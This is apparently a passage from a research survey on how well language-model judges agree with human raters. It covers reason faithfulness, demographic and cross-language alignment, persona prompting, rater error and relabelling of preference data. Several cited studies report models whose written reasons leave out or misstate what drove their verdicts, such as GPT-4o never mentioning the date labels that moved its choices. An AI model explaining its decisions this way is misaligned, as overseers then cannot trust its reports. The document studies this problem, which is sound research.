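The example assumes that each party's verdict depends on the reason it gives, which isn't always true of people. *Stranger than Fiction* describes an experiment in which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt told participants about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use contraception and feel closer afterwards. Most participants said this was wrong but struggled to say why. Some predicted psychological damage, although the story describes none. According to *Just wrong?*, the classic interpretation is that people reach the verdict by intuition and come up with reasons later. An annotator who ticks "promise-keeping" may therefore be explaining a verdict that had another cause.

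A judge's stated reasons can also omit what affected its verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) gave six judges pairs of answers with invented labels, then swapped only the labels. Swapping "1950" and "2025" moved GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points on factual questions and 16 on creative writing, but GPT-4o never mentioned the dates in its written reasons. Two other judges mentioned them in about half of their reasons on the factual questions, yet their verdicts still shifted by over 30 points. These models are old, and the cases weren't moral ones.

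Some evidence, however, suggests that a model's stated reasoning does affect its verdict. *MoReBench* replaced three models' reasoning on moral dilemmas with an expert's argument for the opposite action, and this could change the models' choices. The paper calls the reasoning "moderately faithful". The test shows that text written before a verdict can influence it, but not that a model's own reasoning usually determines its verdict.

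The mix of reasons a tester finds can also depend on when the model gives them. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) found that models appealed more to duties when reasoning before a verdict and more to consequences when explaining it afterwards.

A tester should not simply prompt a judge for more human-like reasons, because this can change the judge's explanations without changing how it reaches its verdicts. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tried a prompt of this kind and found that the explanations became closer to people's but less faithful to the models' own decisions.

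### Testing reasons by changing the case

A better test is whether a stated reason predicts the next verdict. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tried this with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases. A second model saw the first model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, both with and without the first model's explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

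(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For example, if an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the score is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Scores for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37% across seven datasets on health, business and ethics. A model's own explanation also raised accuracy more than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, so stated reasons seem to contain some information about how a model decides.

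The models' explanations were least informative on moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit, where the average score was only 6%. In one dilemma, four men would die if the car continued straight and four women would die if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The stated principle explains only the first choice, while a preference for saving women would explain both. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question.

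*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) compared people's moral ratings with those of four models, using 30 short scenarios and reworded versions that changed the meaning but kept most of the words. In the study, 374 people rated one version or the other from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The correlation between people's average ratings and each model's was between 0.97 and 0.99 on the original scenarios, but between 0.46 and 0.64 on the reworded ones.

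| | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 |
| Campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.35 | 3.81 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shave him | 0.48 | −3.82 |

Part of the drop in correlation is probably due to the reworded scenarios themselves. Some were absurd, such as closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito, and people's average ratings of the new versions clustered nearer the middle of the scale, which tends to lower correlations. But that can't explain why GPT-4o-mini gave nearly the same rating to freeing the guilty as to freeing the innocent. All four models are old, and current ones may well respond to such changes. Still, the problem didn't show in the near-perfect correlation on the original scenarios.

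A tester could use the same approach to compare a judge's reasons with people's without relying on the reasons they state. In Nadia's case, the tester would change only the promise in one version and only the tone in another, then check which change alters the human verdicts and which alters the judge's. Different raters should see different versions, because someone who sees them all may try to be consistent.

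## Whose judgments the judges agree with

Raters who care more about a broken promise than a rude text may be spread evenly across demographic groups or concentrated in one age group, religion or country. If they are concentrated, a judge can agree well with one group and poorly with another, and the overall agreement rate won't show the difference.

The overall rate is a weighted average over groups:

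overall agreement = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

A judge's overall agreement rate is the average of its agreement rates with each group of raters, weighted by each group's share of the ratings. Suppose a judge agrees 85% of the time with a group that supplies 80% of the ratings, and 60% of the time with a group that supplies the other 20%. Overall agreement is 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 60%, or 80%. If the tester gives the groups equal weight, it falls to 72.5%, although the judge's verdicts are the same.

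Majority labels can completely hide the judgments of a smaller group of raters. If eight of the ten people who rate each item come from the larger group, the majority label will nearly always match that group's view when the two groups disagree. A judge could then match the majority label on almost every item while siding against the smaller group whenever the groups differ.

### Telling a group difference from an individual one

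To test whether a judge agrees more with some groups of raters than with others, a tester needs ratings linked to the raters' backgrounds and an agreement rate for each group. The tester also has to check that any gap between groups is larger than ordinary variation between individuals would produce.

Suppose the larger group in the example has 80 raters and the smaller one has 20, each rater labels 100 items, and the judge's agreement with individual raters has a standard deviation of 10 points within each group. The standard error of the gap is then 10 × √(1/80 + 1/20), or 2.5 points. A 25-point gap is far larger than chance would explain, but a four-point gap could easily be luck. A tester who treated the 10,000 ratings as independent would get a standard error of about 1.2 points and might report the four-point gap as real. A simple safeguard is to shuffle the group labels among the raters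 many times and count how often a gap at least as large as the observed one appears.

A real gap doesn't prove that the judge favours one group's views, because members of some groups disagree more with each other, and no judge can agree with them individually as often. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, found that agreement within groups varied among US raters of chatbot safety. White raters were the most likely to converge on one answer and multiracial raters the least, though Latino raters scored highest on a standard reliability measure. A tester should therefore compare a judge's agreement with each group to the agreement within that group.

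### Datasets that record who the raters are

Aroyo and colleagues built DICES from conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Safety datasets typically have three to five raters per conversation, too few to compare groups, so DICES has at least 60. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked people to talk with several models about topics they chose themselves, including ones that divide their communities, and to rate the responses.

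Two newer collections cover more countries or more comparisons. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) releases Community Alignment, a set of human comparisons in several languages. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) generates synthetic comparisons from people's answers to an international values survey.

| | People | Countries | Material |
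|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-990 | 173 | US and India | 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings each |
| DICES-350 | 104 | US | 350 conversations, with 104 ratings each |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 75 countries of birth | 8,011 conversations with 21 models |
| Community Alignment | 15,000 in the accompanying survey | US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | 233,319 comparisons |
| PLURAL | None directly (survey answers) | 20 | About 500,000 synthetic comparisons |

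Even these collections have few raters in each group when a tester combines attributes. The plan for DICES-350 was ten raters for each combination of three age groups and four ethnic groups, and ten people are too few to show reliably what young Asian Americans consider unsafe. PRISM has more people, but they all speak English and are disproportionately White, Western and educated.

PRISM also shows how hard it is to distinguish a group's preferences from differences between individuals. When Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by participants' ratings, one model rose seven places among participants in Africa and another fell seven places among those in Asia. But rankings from random samples of 100 participants also varied enough that the top ten models were hard to tell apart, so a shift in one region isn't by itself evidence of a regional preference.

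Group differences can also go undetected because the responses are too similar. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a response that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If both responses are secular, the two groups may well make the same choice.

The responses being compared often don't include one that would reveal how groups differ. When the researchers sampled four responses from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets, averaged across models, included one that expressed traditional values. Two groups that always disagreed when a traditional response was available, and otherwise always agreed, would agree on 85% of such sets despite being completely divided over religion. Asking the model for four responses with diverse values raised the share to 60%, which would cut the two groups' agreement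 to 40%. A judge that appears to match every group equally well may therefore have been tested on responses that don't reveal the groups' differences.

### Which groups the judges match

Early work found that language models' answers are closer to those of some groups than others. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) showed this with US opinion surveys, and NLPositionality (2023) found similar imbalances in datasets and models.

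*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) is the most direct recent test of judges. In it, 23 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters rated texts on a five-point scale for offensiveness, politeness or intimacy. The human ratings came from 971 people and covered 7,210 texts, with about six ratings per text.

The study compared distributions of ratings with the formula

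s = 1 − (distance between the distributions) / 4.

The distance is the share of ratings that would have to move to make the distributions identical, multiplied by the number of steps each has to move. A score s of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means that all the raters are at one end of the scale and the judge is at the other. In one case, four men and four women rated an angry comment about laws on women's bodies on a five-point scale. Two men chose 2 and two chose 3, while two women chose 1, one chose 3 and one chose 5. Both groups have the same average rating, but s between them is only 0.75.

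When the judges were not told whose view to take, their ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated raters. For instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, s was on average 0.047 higher for White raters than for Black raters, equivalent to moving about 19% of the ratings by one step. The gap shrank when Occhipinti and colleagues matched the number of raters per text, but the order stayed the same. They also cite an earlier study of two proprietary models, which likewise found that the judges' ratings were furthest from those of Black raters.

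Privilege alone doesn't explain which groups the judges matched best. They agreed more with college graduates than with people with postgraduate degrees, and their agreement with men and women differed by less than 0.01. Age had no consistent effect. Most instruction-tuned models were closest to the youngest raters, while the untuned versions were generally closest to the oldest. These results cover three rating tasks in English and no frontier models, so they may not apply to a current judge choosing between two responses.

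Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found similar problems in reward models, which matched several demographic groups poorly on controversial topics and could systematically reward harmful stereotypes.

The evidence on politics is less direct because it comes from what models write rather than how they judge. Zhang, Milli and colleagues placed people and 21 models on two scales that correlate with common political divides. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from security to self-expression. The models' English responses were almost all secular and self-expressive, a position that covered only 41% of people's preferences. A judge with the same leaning would probably prefer such responses too, but this needs a separate test.

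*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) compared seven models with national survey answers. The models were closer to the United States, Canada, Chile and the Czech Republic, among others, and further from China, India and Indonesia. Countries whose answers were closer to those of other countries also tended to be closer to the models, so a model may match a country well partly because opinion there is typical.

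Country is also a rough proxy for a person's values. In all five countries that Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed, substantial numbers of people held every combination of positions on the two value scales, so a judge that matched the average Brazilian would still disagree with many Brazilians.

### Moral judgments across languages

The largest comparisons across cultures use the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) used about 40 million of its answers and put 460 such dilemmas to 19 models, all now old, in 107 languages.

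For each model, they recorded how often it spared humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the unfit, and people of high status over people of low status. With p for the model's six shares and h for people's, the misalignment score is

√(Σₖ (pₖ − hₖ)²),

which runs from 0 to about 2.45. Only three models, all versions of Llama 3 or 3.1, scored below 0.6, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 25 percentage points per preference. The worst matches tended to exaggerate. GPT-4o mini, for example, spared humans over pets every time, and poorly matched models protected women, the young and people of high status much more consistently than people did.

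A low score doesn't always mean a model shares people's priorities. Suppose people favour one side 70% of the time on all six preferences. A model that always chooses the more popular side would score 0.73, while a model that chooses at random would score 0.49. As with the forum dilemmas of Russo and colleagues, the measure penalises firm answers more than indifferent ones.

The models' preferences also changed with the language of the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B, which matched human preferences best overall, always spared humans over animals in most languages, but not always in a cluster that included Georgian and Filipino. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) also found that a single model's departures from human preferences varied by language. Some of this variation is probably noise from translation. When Jin and colleagues reworded dilemmas within 14 languages, two Llama models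 gave the same answer to at least four of five versions only 76% of the time.

They found no general penalty for less widely spoken languages. On their measure, where lower is better, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.58 in English and 0.37 in Luxembourgish. But *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that on other moral questions, models generally did best in English, even when the researchers scored each language against majority labels from its own speakers. The two findings are compatible, because the first concerns the strength of a model's preferences across many languages, and the second concerns whether it picks the majority's answer to particular questions. Addressing a judge in someone's language does not guarantee that it will judge as they do.

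The effect of changing the language is also unclear. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) points out that most tests change the language of the question without separating it from the language the model reasons in. A tester could separate them by asking a question in Hindi and having the judge reason in English, and then doing the reverse.

A newer study, *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, ACL 2026), had models rank values instead of deciding cases. Each of 12 models and 35 people living in 22 countries sorted 140 value statements into nine levels of priority, with only eight places at the top. The people's rankings fell into three broad viewpoints, which the researchers called empathic protection (22 people), civic decency (8), and liberty and accountability (5).

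The models matched none of these closely. Even when the researchers compared each model's average ranking with whichever viewpoint suited it best, the correlation was typically 0.14 and never above 0.33. (Their main measures also show a weak match, but they are hard to interpret, because they infer a model's value structure from how its rankings vary between runs. Two models that gave identical rankings every time got no score at all.)

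Some models may not have a stable ranking to compare. When the researchers reworded the prompt, GPT-5.1's average rankings before and after correlated at only 0.10 in one setting and 0.30 in another. A finding that a model shares some culture's priorities could therefore result from the prompt's wording.

### Asking the judge to take someone's place

An obvious remedy is persona prompting, which means telling the judge whose view to take. Occhipinti and colleagues added a short profile of a rater to the prompt, with details such as gender and race, and left the question unchanged. They then measured whether s rose or fell for the group the profile described.

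Profiles had an average effect close to zero on the 12 instruction-tuned models, helping five, hurting five and making no difference to two. They slightly improved the match with White raters and men, but worsened it with women, Asian raters and Black raters. The match worsened most on offensiveness, where a profile lowered s by 0.074 for Black raters and by 0.087 for Black women.

Stereotyping seems to explain much of this. The table shows how far each group's average rating differed from the overall average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how far the matching profile shifted the judges' ratings.

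| | Actual difference | Shift caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Black raters, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| White raters, offensiveness | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian raters, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The judges exaggerated a real difference for Black raters, showed one for women that wasn't real, and shifted in the wrong direction for Asian raters. Overshooting can't fully explain the drop in s for Black raters, because the judges overshot by only 0.028 while s fell by 0.074, nearly the full size of the shift. This suggests that the judges already rated the comments about as offensive as Black raters did, or more so, before they saw a profile, so almost any upward shift made the match worse.

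The reverse happened with politeness. Without a profile, the judges rated emails at 0.38 on average, against 0.58 for people. Profiles mostly raised the ratings, which improved the match, but only five of 11 moved the judges in the direction in which the group differed. The improvement alone therefore doesn't show that the judges had learned the groups' perspectives. A useful control is to give the judge the wrong group's profile. If that improves the match as much as the right one, the profile is only correcting a general error.

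Larger models matched people better overall but responded to profiles no better than smaller ones did. Models without instruction tuning improved slightly with profiles for every group, by 0.014 on average, so Occhipinti and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning causes the uneven effect.

A large change in a model's answers when it is given a persona isn't evidence of accuracy either. In *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025), which used models that are now old, political personas shifted the answers more than any other kind. A model could produce that result by caricaturing both sides.

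Information about a person's values appears to predict their judgments better than demographic labels do. Occhipinti and colleagues cite 2025 studies in which raters' own values or past ratings were better predictors than their demographics. This fits the earlier result that steering models with value profiles brought them closer to forum commenters, while giving them an age and gender did not.

Models can also be trained to reflect a particular country's values. Agarwal and colleagues report that training on PLURAL brought models up to 27.7% closer to the target countries' survey answers than strong alternatives did. In a blind test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan also judged the trained models' responses more representative of their national values. However, the training comparisons were synthetic, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026)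 warns that synthetic preference data can shift decisions from the people who would have labeled the data to the judge and whoever prompts it.

### How much each group should count

Even with perfect measurements for every group, a developer has to decide how much weight to give each group. In this invented example, those weights determine which of two judges to use. The lopsided judge is the one from the start of the section.

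| | Lopsided judge | Even judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the larger group | 85% | 78% |
| Agreement with the smaller group | 60% | 76% |
| Weighted 80 to 20, by population | 80.0% | 77.6% |
| Weighted equally | 72.5% | 77.0% |
| Weighted 30 to 70, by who is affected | 67.5% | 76.6% |

The even judge is the better choice if the smaller group gets more than about 30% of the weight, but the agreement rates don't show whether it should.

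The main appeal of weighting by population is that it treats every person alike. But the developer must first choose the population, which could be the chatbot's users, a country's citizens or everyone alive. The UK and the US account for roughly 40% of PRISM's participants but about 5% of the world's population. A smaller group can also be outvoted every time on the questions that matter most to it. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting 100 people choose a model for everyone in the US. A group of only White people appeared to serve the whole population at least as well on average as a representative group, but its choices left non-White people worse off.

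Weighting by who is affected makes more sense when the harm from a wrong verdict falls mainly on one group, as it may with slurs. It would also change the case of the mother who wants to read her son's messages, because PRISM accepted only adults, so a fifteen-year-old's view of that exchange has no weight. However, people disagree about who is affected and by how much, and being affected doesn't make someone's judgment impartial.

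A developer might instead give extra weight to minority views, so that a position held by five people in 35 doesn't disappear into the average. A minority view isn't the same as the view of a demographic minority, since people in any group can hold it. This approach protects considerations that most raters overlook, but also views they have considered and rejected for good reasons. Kirk and colleagues ask whether some preferences, such as those that conflict with other people's interests, should count at all.

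Publishing the agreement rate for each group lets readers weight the groups as they choose. Training doesn't allow this, because the policy learns from labels that already reflect some weighting. If the developer doesn't choose that weighting, it will depend on who happened to sign up as a rater.

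## When the human rater is the one in error

A developer who weights different groups of raters, by any method, assumes that each rater would stand by their recorded verdict. But some verdicts are mistakes, so when a language-model judge and a human rater disagree, the rater may be wrong.

Suppose a comparison has a right answer, the judge picks it with probability q, and the rater misses it with probability e. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

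measured agreement = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e.

If a judge is right 95% of the time and the raters err 20% of the time, their agreement rate is 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20, or 77%. A judge that is right 77% of the time has the same agreement rate with perfect raters. We therefore can't distinguish the two judges by agreement rate, although the second makes more than four times as many mistakes as the first.

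A tester who knows e can solve for the judge's accuracy:

q = (measured agreement − e) / (1 − 2e).

This works only if the errors are independent. If the 95%-accurate judge errs only on pairs where the rater also errs, agreement is 85%. If the judge and rater never err on the same pair, it is 75%.

Estimating e from how often raters disagree with each other treats every disagreement as a mistake, an assumption that is in question for value-laden comparisons.

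### Mistakes and differences in values

A rater might choose the gentle eulogy response over the candid one for any of these reasons:

- Inattention: the rater clicks the wrong button or stops reading halfway.
- A missed fact: the rater doesn't notice that the candid response includes a finished six-minute version.
- Confident or polished text: the rater believes that the eulogy will go down well because the gentle response sounds so sure of it.
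- Misread instructions: the task asks which response is more honest, and the rater picks the kinder one.
- Different values: the rater understands everything and thinks that sleep matters more than a better speech on the night before a funeral.

Of the reasons a rater might disagree with a judge, only a difference in values is not an error. To tell it from the others, a tester needs a standard independent of both parties, because the test is meant to measure the judge's accuracy and the rater's recorded verdict may be wrong. The public record can serve as that standard for factual questions, but for value-laden ones the nearest substitute is the rater's own considered view. A rater error is then a verdict that the same rater would withdraw if properly informed and attentive.

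Raters may not realise that a response's tone has influenced them. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowd workers mark errors in responses that models had written in different tones. The researchers also labelled 300 examples for each type of error themselves, as an estimate of the truth. The crowd workers underestimated the rate of factual errors, especially when the response was assertive.

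Inattention is unlikely to explain these errors, because crowd workers in the study's quality checks correctly marked down a response to the wrong prompt more than 97% of the time. The models are old, and Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own labels aren't strictly unbiased. Still, a judge that shared these raters' bias toward confident writing would agree with them more often than one that checked facts carefully.

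Sometimes human labels look wrong because the person reusing them has misunderstood what the raters were asked. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) searched two public datasets for pairs in which raters chose a safe response over an unsafe one. In PKU-SafeRLHF, GPT-4o-mini classed 82.2% of the chosen responses as unsafe, but raters had been choosing the safer of two responses, which needn't be safe. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, the model classed 87.2% of the rejected responses as safe, because raters could reject a response simply for being less helpful.

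### Showing raters the judge's reasons

When an MT-Bench rater's vote differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the rater GPT-4's written judgment. The rater could call the judgment reasonable but keep their choice, call it reasonable and ask to change their choice, or call it wrong. Raters found the judgment reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%.

Some of those changes were probably real corrections. In one example, the task was to write four headlines about bio-energy that handled its ethical dilemmas carefully. GPT-4 preferred the response whose headlines mentioned ethics. The other response's headlines didn't, which a rater could easily have missed. But in about 41% of cases, raters found GPT-4's judgment reasonable and kept their own choice. They seem to have thought both verdicts were defensible, so it would be wrong to count those votes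 as errors.

The 34% isn't an estimate of rater error either, because Zheng and colleagues reopened only the disagreements. Every correction therefore moved towards the judge, and cases where a rater had agreed with GPT-4 by mistake stayed as they were. Suppose a judge and a rater agree on 85 of 100 pairs. If the rater changes 34% of the other 15 verdicts, agreement rises to 90%. If the rater also read an argument for the opposite answer on each of the 85 agreed pairs, and changed 6% of those verdicts, the gain would disappear.

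The raters also saw an argument for only one side, so fluent writing may have swayed some of them. Other studies guard against this. *RITE* (2026) collects blind ratings before showing annotators any rationales, and treats only the blind ratings as primary evidence. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) withholds model outputs until annotators have made an initial judgment.

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) showed two adjudicators the original label along with two models' answers and reasons. If the adjudicators couldn't agree, the majority of five labels decided: theirs, the original and the two models'. When the two models agreed with each other, one adjudicator's support was therefore enough to overturn the original label.

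### Blind re-adjudication

A fairer method is to have people judge the disputed items again without knowing who gave which verdict. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, did this for four datasets that record whether a text is factually consistent with its source. A group of four models, all now old, relabelled 160 items from each dataset. Where the models disagreed with the original label, two experts judged the item without seeing either answer.

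| | Models disagreed with the label | Experts found the label wrong | Share of disagreements that were label errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

When the models were more than 95% confident, over two-thirds of the labels they disagreed with were wrong. Correcting the labels raised GPT-4's accuracy from 73% to 83%.

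Blinding removed the pressure to side with the models, but Nahum and colleagues didn't reopen items on which the models and the label agreed, so the models' measured accuracy as a group could only rise. The experts, two of the paper's authors, agreed on only 75.7% of the items they re-examined before discussion and 93.2% after it. If experts differ this much about whether a text matches its source, re-adjudicating a value-laden comparison will be even harder.

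In a more recent audit, *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) took 990 items from three benchmarks, including preference data, and rechecked every item where either GPT-6 Astra or JEV, a much cheaper judge, contradicted the benchmark's label. As controls, they added 20 items where both judges matched the label, and they hid the labels and verdicts from the annotator. The human decisions confirmed 18 of the 20 control labels and were inconclusive on the other two. This is reassuring, but 20 items can't rule out an error rate of up to about 14% among labels that both judges match.

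The table shows the decisions on items where both judges contradicted the label.

| | Items | Label was right | Judges were right | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (is the answer supported by the evidence?) | 26 | 1 | 24 | 1 |
| RewardBench (which response is better?) | 14 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| JudgeBench (which response is better, mostly on problems with a correct answer?) | 15 | 4 | 1 | 10 |

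The judges were nearly always right when the annotator could check an answer against supplied evidence, but not when the task was to choose the better response. GPT-6 Astra contradicted 24 JudgeBench labels, including those that JEV matched. The human decisions supported the label on five of these and GPT-6 Astra on two. On the other 17, they supported neither.

These are errors in benchmark labels, and not all of those labels came from human raters. The audit also relied on one annotator, a member of the research team. Claude Fable 5.1 made a second pass, and an author resolved the 39 items on which the two differed. On RewardBench, the annotator and Claude gave the same answer only 58% of the time.

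### Asking the same rater again

Re-adjudication replaces one person's verdict with another's, so it can't show what the original rater would say on reflection. Asking the same rater again comes closer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot responses to their own past queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had originally called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

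If a rater has a stable preference on each pair and departs from it by chance with probability e, two of the rater's verdicts on the same pair match with probability (1 − e)² + e². A 68% match rate implies an e of 20%, the figure in the opening example. Even a judge that always chose the rater's stable preference would match only 80% of the recorded verdicts. The estimate is rough because with 75 comparisons e could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 31%, and because a change to "about the same" counted as a mismatch.

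Rater inconsistency doesn't fully explain a judge's poor accuracy, however. When participants had a strong preference, a language-model judge predicted 59.6% of their choices. The 73.9% repeat rate for these comparisons implies a rater error rate, e, of about 15%, and correcting for it raises the judge's accuracy only to about 64%.

A repeat test also misses stable mistakes, because a rater who always trusts confident writing will probably make the same choice twice. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *VariErr NLI* by having raters review the reasons for their labels. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label. At least a month later, they judged everyone's explanations, including their own, without names attached.

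In a study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, annotators upheld 88.6% of their own explanations for their labels. The study counted a label as an error only if none of the annotators who had given it still upheld their explanation, which was true of 129 of 878 labels (15%). Removing these errors raised Krippendorff's alpha only from 0.35 to 0.50, so much of the disagreement was among labels that annotators still upheld. Unlike the MT-Bench raters, these annotators saw the reasons for every label anyone had given, which made the review less one-sided. But the task was about the meaning of sentences, and the share of errors may be quite different for moral cases.

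### Relabelling dissent as noise

Going back to raters is slow, so some researchers let models correct the labels instead. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the labels that a model scored negatively (25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of a summary-comparison dataset) and used the result as ground truth. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) built small "clean" sets by reversing any label that three language models all judged wrong. Agreement among three models is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent judges, since Hossain and colleagues found that three frontier judges were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones.

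*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 38.97% of HH-RLHF's labels are noise, whereas *RLTHF* reversed 25%. The gap suggests that such figures depend heavily on the method. If 39% of labels were independent mistakes, two raters would agree on only 52% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Some of this "noise" is probably close calls and differences in values.

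Changing human labels to match a judge can erase real disagreement between raters. Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer the gentle eulogy response, 30 prefer the candid one, and all of them would stand by their choice. A judge that always picks the gentle response agrees with 70% of them. If a developer reverses every label the judge disputes, agreement rises to 100%, and the developer can report having removed 30% label noise. A reward model trained on the original labels would learn to score the gentle response about 0.85 points higher. The changed labels are unanimous, so they put no limit on that gap. If most of the 30 raters come from one group, the change also removes that group's view from the data.

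### A procedure for separating the two

A tester can estimate how many disagreements are rater errors by going back to the original raters.

1. The tester samples pairs on which the judge and the rater agreed, as well as pairs on which they disagreed.
2. After a delay, the same rater judges each pair again, with the responses in the opposite order and both earlier verdicts hidden.
3. The rater then rereads the exact question and sees any relevant facts that a third party has checked, plus a short case for each response. The two cases are about equally long, appear in random order and don't identify their authors.
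4. The rater keeps the original verdict, changes it or marks both responses as defensible, and gives a reason.
5. The tester counts a withdrawn verdict as a rater error. A verdict that the rater keeps is a difference in values, unless the reason depends on a false factual claim. A pair with two defensible responses is neither.

Two studies already include some checks for rater error. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) repeated items after a long delay with the order reversed, and included pairs of identical responses to catch inattentive raters. Its raters, who were scoring similarity, gave 46 of the 48 identical pairs the maximum score. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) repeated 20 scenarios with each participant to distinguish personal preferences from careless answers.

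Suppose a judge and a set of raters agree on 800 of 1,000 pairs, and the tester has the raters re-examine 100 agreements and 100 disagreements. They change 30 of their verdicts on the disagreements and five on the agreements. At those rates, the raters erred on 60 of the 200 disagreements and 40 of the 800 agreements, or about 10% of all pairs. The judge's agreement with their revised verdicts is therefore (800 − 40 + 60) / 1,000, or 82%. Re-examining only the disagreements would have given 86%.

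The tester should focus mostly on the agreed pairs, because each change found there represents eight pairs in the full set, compared with two for a change found among the disagreements. The 70 disagreements where the raters reconsidered and stood by their verdicts should keep their original labels.

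## Whether better agreement on labels gives a better trained model

Even with clean human labels, a developer has to decide how much a judge's agreement with them matters for training. The judge usually affects the policy only through a reward model, so a gain in agreement can fail to improve the policy, and a judge with mediocre agreement can still produce a good one.

### The first models trained on AI labels

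RLAIF began with Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, which trained a model in two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. It then criticised and revised its own answers according to principles drawn at random from a list of 16, and the researchers trained a new model on the revisions. In the second stage, the new model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt, and a judge chose between them using a prompt that contained one principle drawn at random from another set of 16. One of these principles was to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

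The judge supplied 182,831 labels for harmlessness and people supplied 135,296 for helpfulness. A single reward model learned from both.

The researchers found that the judge's probabilities made much better labels than its bare choices. When the judge reasoned in writing first, its probabilities ended up close to 0 or 1, and the policy learned to give more extreme responses. Squeezing the probabilities into the range from 40% to 60% improved the results. Under the reward model's formula, a label of 60% corresponds to a score lead of 0.4 points and a label of 99% to a lead of 4.6. Squeezing doesn't change which response the judge prefers, so the agreement rate stays the same while the policy improves. (The researchers judged this improvement informally, by reading responses.)

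Crowd workers rated the policy trained on AI harmlessness labels as significantly more harmless than one trained on human labels. But the comparison was uneven, because the policy trained on human labels was tested against a different standard from the one used to label its training data. The people who supplied those labels had compared responses only for harm, which probably rewarded canned refusals such as "I can't answer that". For the final tests, Anthropic told crowd workers to prefer a thoughtful response to an evasive one if both were equally harmless.

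### How closely PaLM 2's labels matched people's

Lee and colleagues compared human and AI labels directly, which *Constitutional AI* did not do. Their judge was PaLM 2 L, the largest of three Google models. With the best prompt for each task, it matched human labels on 78.0% of summary pairs, 69.1% of pairs compared for helpfulness and 72.1% of those compared for harmlessness.

The best prompts raised agreement by only one to three points over the plainest ones. Giving the judge eight worked examples lowered agreement on summaries to 69.8%, and averaging over 16 varied sets of written reasons lowered it to as low as 72.8%. The judge's size mattered more. PaLM 2 S matched 73.8% of the summary labels, while PaLM 2 XS matched only 62.7%.

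Lee and colleagues considered 78% agreement good in absolute terms because human agreement on the same dataset was 73% to 77%. The human figures come from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the project that collected the comparisons. Its researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, and hired labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time.

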